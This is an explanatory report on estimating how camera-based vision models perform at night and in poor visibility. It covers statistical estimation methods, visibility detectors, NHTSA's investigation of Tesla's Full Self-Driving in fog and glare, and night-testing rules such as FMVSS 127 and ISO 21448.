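When covariate shift is a fair assumption, the standard method is importance weighting, which *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) summarizes. The tester gives each labelled day image a weight and calculates the weighted error rate:

weight = how common such images are in the new condition / how common they are by day

Suppose 5% of day images show deep shadow, and the model gets 20% of those wrong and 2% of the rest. At dusk, 60% of the images resemble the ones in deep shadow. Their weight is 60/5, or 12, and the weight of the others is 40/95, or about 0.42. The estimated error rate at dusk is:

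0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%

The method fails on images taken at midnight. A noisy frame lit by one distant lamp has zero probability density under the distribution of day images, so the calculation would divide by zero.

Describing images too coarsely can hide this gap. If average brightness is the only feature, a shaded doorway at noon may match a pavement at midnight, even though the midnight image has far more noise. Garg and colleagues tested a version that describes images only by the model's confidence. This avoids the gap as long as the day images cover the same range of confidence as the night images, but it assumes that answers with a given confidence are right equally often in both conditions. On the separately collected ImageNet images, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.8 for ATC.

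#### The Ben-David bound

Instead of estimating the night error, one can try to find an upper limit for it. Shai Ben-David and colleagues derived the best-known limit of this kind. For a classifier with two possible answers, it is:

night error ≤ day error + D + λ

- Day error comes from the labelled day images.
- D is the largest difference between day and night in how often any two models of the same type disagree. In principle, a tester can estimate it without labels.
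- λ is the lowest sum of day error and night error that any single model of that type could achieve. It can't be measured without night labels, and it may be large if some night images contain too little information for any model.

The bound also tends to be useless for day and night even if λ is zero. A neural network can easily distinguish a bright image from a very dark one, so there can be two networks that always agree by day and always disagree at night. D is then 1, so the upper bound on the night error is 100% or more. Baek and colleagues point out that such bounds get looser as the shift gets larger.

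### Labelling a small random sample

The alternative is to label some of the night images. If a model is right on a share a of all night images and the operator labels n of them at random, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about:

1.96 × √(a × (1 − a) / n)

Researchers report the average error of their estimators, which is a less demanding figure. The average error of a random sample is about 0.8 × √(a × (1 − a) / n). If the true accuracy is 70%, this gives:

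| Labelled night images | 95% margin (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±16 | 6.7 |
| 100 | ±9 | 3.7 |
| 300 | ±5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 1.2 |

The same formula shows how many random labels would match an estimator's reported error, again for an accuracy of 70%:

| Estimator and test | Average error (points) | Labels with the same average error |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, separately collected ImageNet images, Garg and colleagues | 0.8 | 2,100 |
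| ATC with a threshold per class, Li and colleagues | 2.9 | 160 |
| ATC, Li and colleagues | 4.4 | 70 |
| ALine-D, wildlife cameras, Baek and colleagues | 5.0 | 55 |
| ATC, wildlife cameras, Baek and colleagues | 12.1 | 9 |

When the shift is mild, ATC can therefore estimate accuracy as well as thousands of labels would, but on the wildlife cameras it did only as well as nine. The operator can't tell in advance which case a dark street resembles, whereas the margin of error of a random labelled sample doesn't depend on how the model behaves in the dark.

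A few labels can also test ATC's weakest assumption. In the example with 1,000 night images, the operator could label 60 of the 700 confident answers. If all 60 are right, the rule of three limits the error rate among confident answers to about 5%. If 380 of the 700 were wrong, labelling even ten of them at random would almost certainly reveal an error. The unlabelled images are still useful because they show how many answers fall on each side of the threshold.

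Like any night test, the sample needs to cover many places and nights, and it needs enough frames with people in them. If one frame in a thousand shows a visitor, 300 random frames will probably contain nobody, and the operator will learn about false alarms but not about misses. Anirudh and Turaga (2014) addressed this in *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* by estimating false detections and missed objects separately. For misses, they used pooled testing, a method from the study of disease in which one test covers samples from several people. They obtained good estimates after a person had checked only 5–10% of the data.

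An annotator can't find a person who is invisible in the frame. For a car park, the operator can get around this by asking staff to walk through it at recorded times on several nights and then checking whether the model reported them.

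## Restricting use and detecting poor visibility when performance in the dark is unknown

Operators can measure a camera's miss rate in the dark by staging walks through a car park at night. Those who can't run this test, or who need the camera working before anyone has run it, can restrict the camera's use instead. The supplier declares an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes darkness, and the system stops or hands over to a person when it gets dark.

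If the car park camera works only by day, the unknown night miss rate drops out of the calculation, and the estimate of the overall miss rate narrows from a range of 1.5% to 26.5% to the noon rate of about 2%. But people still walk through the car park at night, so the operator has to hire a guard for those hours or install lamps that keep the site at least as bright as the darkest conditions in the supplier's test.

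The restriction also has to take effect. Suppose a detector hands over to the guard when it senses darkness, but fails to do so in a share m of the night cases. The vision model then works alone in those cases, and its misses add this much to the overall miss rate:

w_night × m × r_undetected

Here, r_undetected is the model's failure rate in the cases where the detector failed. It can't exceed 1, so the addition is at most w_night × m. If a quarter of visitors come at night and the detector fails in 1% of night cases, the addition is at most 0.25 percentage points, even for a model that detects nobody in the dark. To calculate this limit, the operator needs to know m but not the model's failure rate at night.

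The model's average night failure rate may be too low an estimate of r_undetected, because the same murky frames can cause both the detector and the model to fail. This overlap is likely when they use the same camera. If the detector fails in 5% of night cases and the model in 20%, using the average rate implies that both fail in 1% of night cases. The figure could be as high as 5% if the model fails whenever the detector does.

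### From sensing to stopping

A manual can prohibit use in poor visibility, but enforcing that exclusion requires the system to detect poor visibility, determine that it is poor enough to matter and warn someone, who then has to respond in time. If each of these four steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all four work only about 81% of the time.

Light fades over many minutes at dusk, so a detector has time to register the change, but a car can round a bend into low sun within a second. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 28 metres per second. If the detector takes one second to detect a fog bank and the driver takes another two and a half to look up and brake, the car travels 97 metres before it starts to slow. It then needs about 55 metres more to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road.

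The decision depends on a threshold, and setting it to reduce missed warnings increases false ones. Suppose visibility is poor for 1% of driving time, and a detector raises the alarm in 99% of those moments but also in 2% of the clear ones. Two out of three alarms are false. Drivers may learn to ignore them, and the manufacturer has a reason to make the detector less sensitive, which would lead to more missed warnings.

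A correct warning can also go unnoticed. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. In 2024, Tesla changed the system's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for its reasons and any supporting studies.

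The driver may not be ready to take over. Tesla checks this mainly with a cabin camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the owner's manual states that this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. So it can be inactive in the dark and in low sun, when many drivers wear sunglasses and a driver is more likely to have to take over.

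Digital Trends also describes a crash in Fairfield, California, just before midnight on 13 October 2026. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure marked with cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility played a part.

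If no person responds, the machine has to reach a safe state by itself. A robot arm can often do this by stopping, but a car that stops in its lane in fog may cause a collision. If the car pulls over instead, it has to find the edge of the road with the same cameras it has just flagged as unreliable.

### Is detecting darkness easier than seeing in it?

A camera-based visibility detector is also a vision component. It classifies images as good enough or not, and noise, glare or unfamiliar scenes can make it wrong. Adding one therefore moves the unknown failure rate from the model to the detector, and a buyer needs the same kind of evidence for the detector as for the model it protects. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials in poor visibility without a missed detection would limit the missed-detection rate m to about 1%. The same number of independent night trials without a model failure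 would limit the model's own night failure rate to about 1%.

Detecting darkness is much easier than recognizing a person in it, because a darkness detector can average over the whole picture. If a million pixels each collect about 10 photoelectrons, the random noise in their average is only about 0.004 photoelectrons. The camera can therefore measure the overall light level precisely even when individual pixels are too noisy to distinguish a dark coat from the wall behind it.

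A system can detect poor visibility without using the camera. A light meter is cheap, and a clock with a table of sunset times works in complete darkness. Both are also easier to test than a person detector, because the tester only needs a reference instrument to compare them against, rather than volunteers and labelled bounding boxes.

The supplier can also set the limit of the ODD at the darkest level it has tested properly, without finding out where the model starts to fail. If that level is 50 lux, the camera hands over below 50 lux, whether or not it would have worked at 40. This loses some useful hours but requires no extrapolation. So the reply largely succeeds for a gradual loss of light at a fixed site, and the remaining problem is much smaller than the original one.

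A meter on the lamp post can read 50 lux while a visitor stands in the shadow of a van at 2 lux, so the supplier has to put the meter in the darkest place that matters or allow for the difference.

Glare and fog are harder to detect than darkness because a light meter measures only brightness. An oncoming headlight raises the meter's reading while hiding the pedestrian beside it, and the reading would also be high in noon fog or low sun. A camera-based detector has to interpret the picture to recognize these hazards, so it has much the same difficulty as the vision model. For example, a road hidden by pale fog can resemble an empty road under a pale sky.

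Another kind of sensor can help detect poor visibility. If radar detects a vehicle 80 metres ahead but the camera doesn't, the system can treat the disagreement as a warning without identifying whether the cause is fog, dust or sun. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues for using other sensors because conditions that blind cameras have little effect on radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

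Two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, probably fail together less often than two programs that share a camera. Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said at the time that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. His objection has some merit, because a radar that mistakes a road sign for an obstacle causes needless braking, and the designer needs a rule for which sensor to trust when they disagree. Agreement between the sensors doesn't prove safety either, since both can miss the same person. A developer would still have to test the combination in fog and glare.

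### NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that system works.

The reported conditions are glare, fog and airborne dust, not ordinary darkness. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote describes darkness as something headlights may clear. The case is therefore evidence about visibility detectors, but it doesn't establish how well FSD works at night.

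NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, reports that in one of them a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. The first stage of the investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, the agency closed that stage and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a closer examination that can lead to a recall.

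NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closes the first stage of its investigation, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The document opening the second stage, with the same title and year, covers 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six more recent incidents that may be related. The vehicle figure counts those equipped with FSD, so it measures the scope of the investigation, not how common the fault is.

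#### What the detector missed

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view, alerted the driver only immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system missed the poor visibility or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of those further crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The safeguard and the model it was supposed to protect thus failed in the same crashes, and this overlap makes r_undetected much higher than an average failure rate.

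A failure rate can't be calculated from these nine crashes, however. NHTSA learned of these cases because they were crashes, and nobody has published how often the detector gave a timely warning in fog or glare. The agency also believes that such crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them uniformly.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the vehicles had had it, though not necessarily prevented them, and it apparently would not have changed the other six. Tesla already knew about the fatal crash when it began the work, so the nine crashes are not an independent test of the update. In March 2026, NHTSA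 did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, but expressed concern about both the original detector and the updated one.

#### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA sent its letter on 2 July 2026. Its 24 requests cover every step from sensing to response, and these are some of them:

| Step | What NHTSA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Sensing | How long the system takes to recognize an obscured view, and which conditions it cannot recognize |
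| Deciding | The thresholds of two versions of the detector, and their counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses |
| Warning | The delay between detection and alert, and whether drivers can dismiss the alert |
| Driver's response | How hand position and other activities affect the driver's ability to intervene |
| Vehicle's response | Whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over |

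The counts in the second row would be most useful for estimating m. The agency also wants to know how many of the detector's training and test examples show fog, glare or dust. A detector can score very well on a test set of nearly all clear road, for the same reason that a daytime model can score well on a mixed set with few night images.

The agency also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking, and whether they led to more missed hazards. It requests monthly mileage since July 2024, split by vehicle model and driving mode but not by visibility, so the mileage alone won't give a crash rate for fog or glare.

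#### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla maintains that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Fox 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which relays a Reuters report. Transport Topics reported that Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment on the upgrade of the investigation.

The company also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. Such a capability could plausibly preserve detail that a camera's usual processing discards, but no software can recover detail from a sensor cell that sunlight has saturated. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim.

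The same letter quotes a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether such statements are accurate. These statements are hard to reconcile with relying on the driver as the safeguard, because a driver who believes them has little reason to watch more closely when fog appears. In practice, the statements also amount to an ODD with no exclusions.

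Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on individual crashes and on changes to the detector. The detector's error counts were still due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends still described the case as an engineering analysis. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion or announced a recall over this problem, so the defect remains an allegation.

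### Rules that require a night test

A regulator can also require manufacturers to test in the dark. NHTSA did so in 2024 with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. In its darkness tests, the ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, about as much as under a full moon, and the only other light comes from the car's own headlights. A dummy crosses the road, stands in the car's path or moves along it, and the car must avoid touching it. The standard covers both low and high beams and tests pedestrian avoidance at up to about 65 kilometres per hour.

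The 2024 rule required most manufacturers to comply by 1 September 2029 and gave small ones another year. The carmakers' main US trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so the date could still change.

FMVSS 127 also requires the braking system to detect when obstructed sensors degrade its performance and to notify the driver. But its test conditions exclude rain, fog, smoke and other airborne particles, and driving towards a low sun. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard without encountering any of the conditions in the FSD investigation. The standard also covers only emergency braking, so a pass would not show that FSD can follow a road in the dark.

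Euro NCAP, a European consumer testing programme, has tested pedestrian braking at night since 2018. The tests cover people crossing a road under street lamps and people walking along an unlit road. The programme is voluntary and gives cars star ratings rather than approving them for sale, but buyers see the ratings, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to do well.

#### What a few staged passes are worth

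Passing such a test shows that this combination of camera, headlights, software and brakes can detect an adult-sized figure in near darkness and stop in time. A failure is even more informative, and the IIHS night tests exposed weaknesses in eight vehicles with good daytime ratings.

The pass supports only a weak claim about the failure rate, though. If a car avoids the dummy in five runs out of five, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 45%. After 20 runs without a hit, it is 14%. These bounds apply only to repeats of the same scenario, with the same dummy on the same dry track. They do not bound the failure rate for a cyclist in the rain or a person kneeling beside a broken-down car, because the staged scenarios are not a random sample of real night driving.

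Manufacturers also know the scenarios in advance and can tune their systems to them. A tester can reduce this problem by varying clothing, speed, position and lighting without announcing the exact combination. Each run would then be stronger evidence, but a test of this size still can't demonstrate a very low failure rate. It works best as a minimum requirement that excludes cars with an obvious weakness at night.

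#### What ISO 21448 asks

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an international standard for road vehicles. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for its situation. A typical example is a camera that has no fault but misses a pedestrian in glare. The standard calls the glare a triggering condition.

It requires developers to consider which scenarios are hazardous and which of those they already know about. For a known hazardous scenario, they have to reduce the risk, for example by improving the system or restricting its use, and then test whether the measure worked. If the safety case depends on a visibility detector, they have to test that too. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

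No one can write a specific test for an unknown hazardous scenario. Under the standard, developers should instead search for such scenarios, for instance with long drives on varied roads and many simulated combinations of conditions, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard doesn't set one failure rate or number of kilometres for every system, so developers have to choose and justify their own targets.

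Manufacturers can foresee darkness, so a missing night test is a known gap in the evidence rather than an unknown scenario. But developers may not foresee a particular combination of conditions, such as a wet road that reflects a shop sign behind a person in dark clothes. Finding such combinations takes varied night driving, since a few staged scenarios are unlikely to include them.

Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should also monitor a system after release, because some hazards will appear only in use. This works only if the records include the conditions at the time. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not reliably pick out crashes in fog or glare from its own data. A manufacturer with this limitation will have trouble noticing a dangerous condition that its tests missed.
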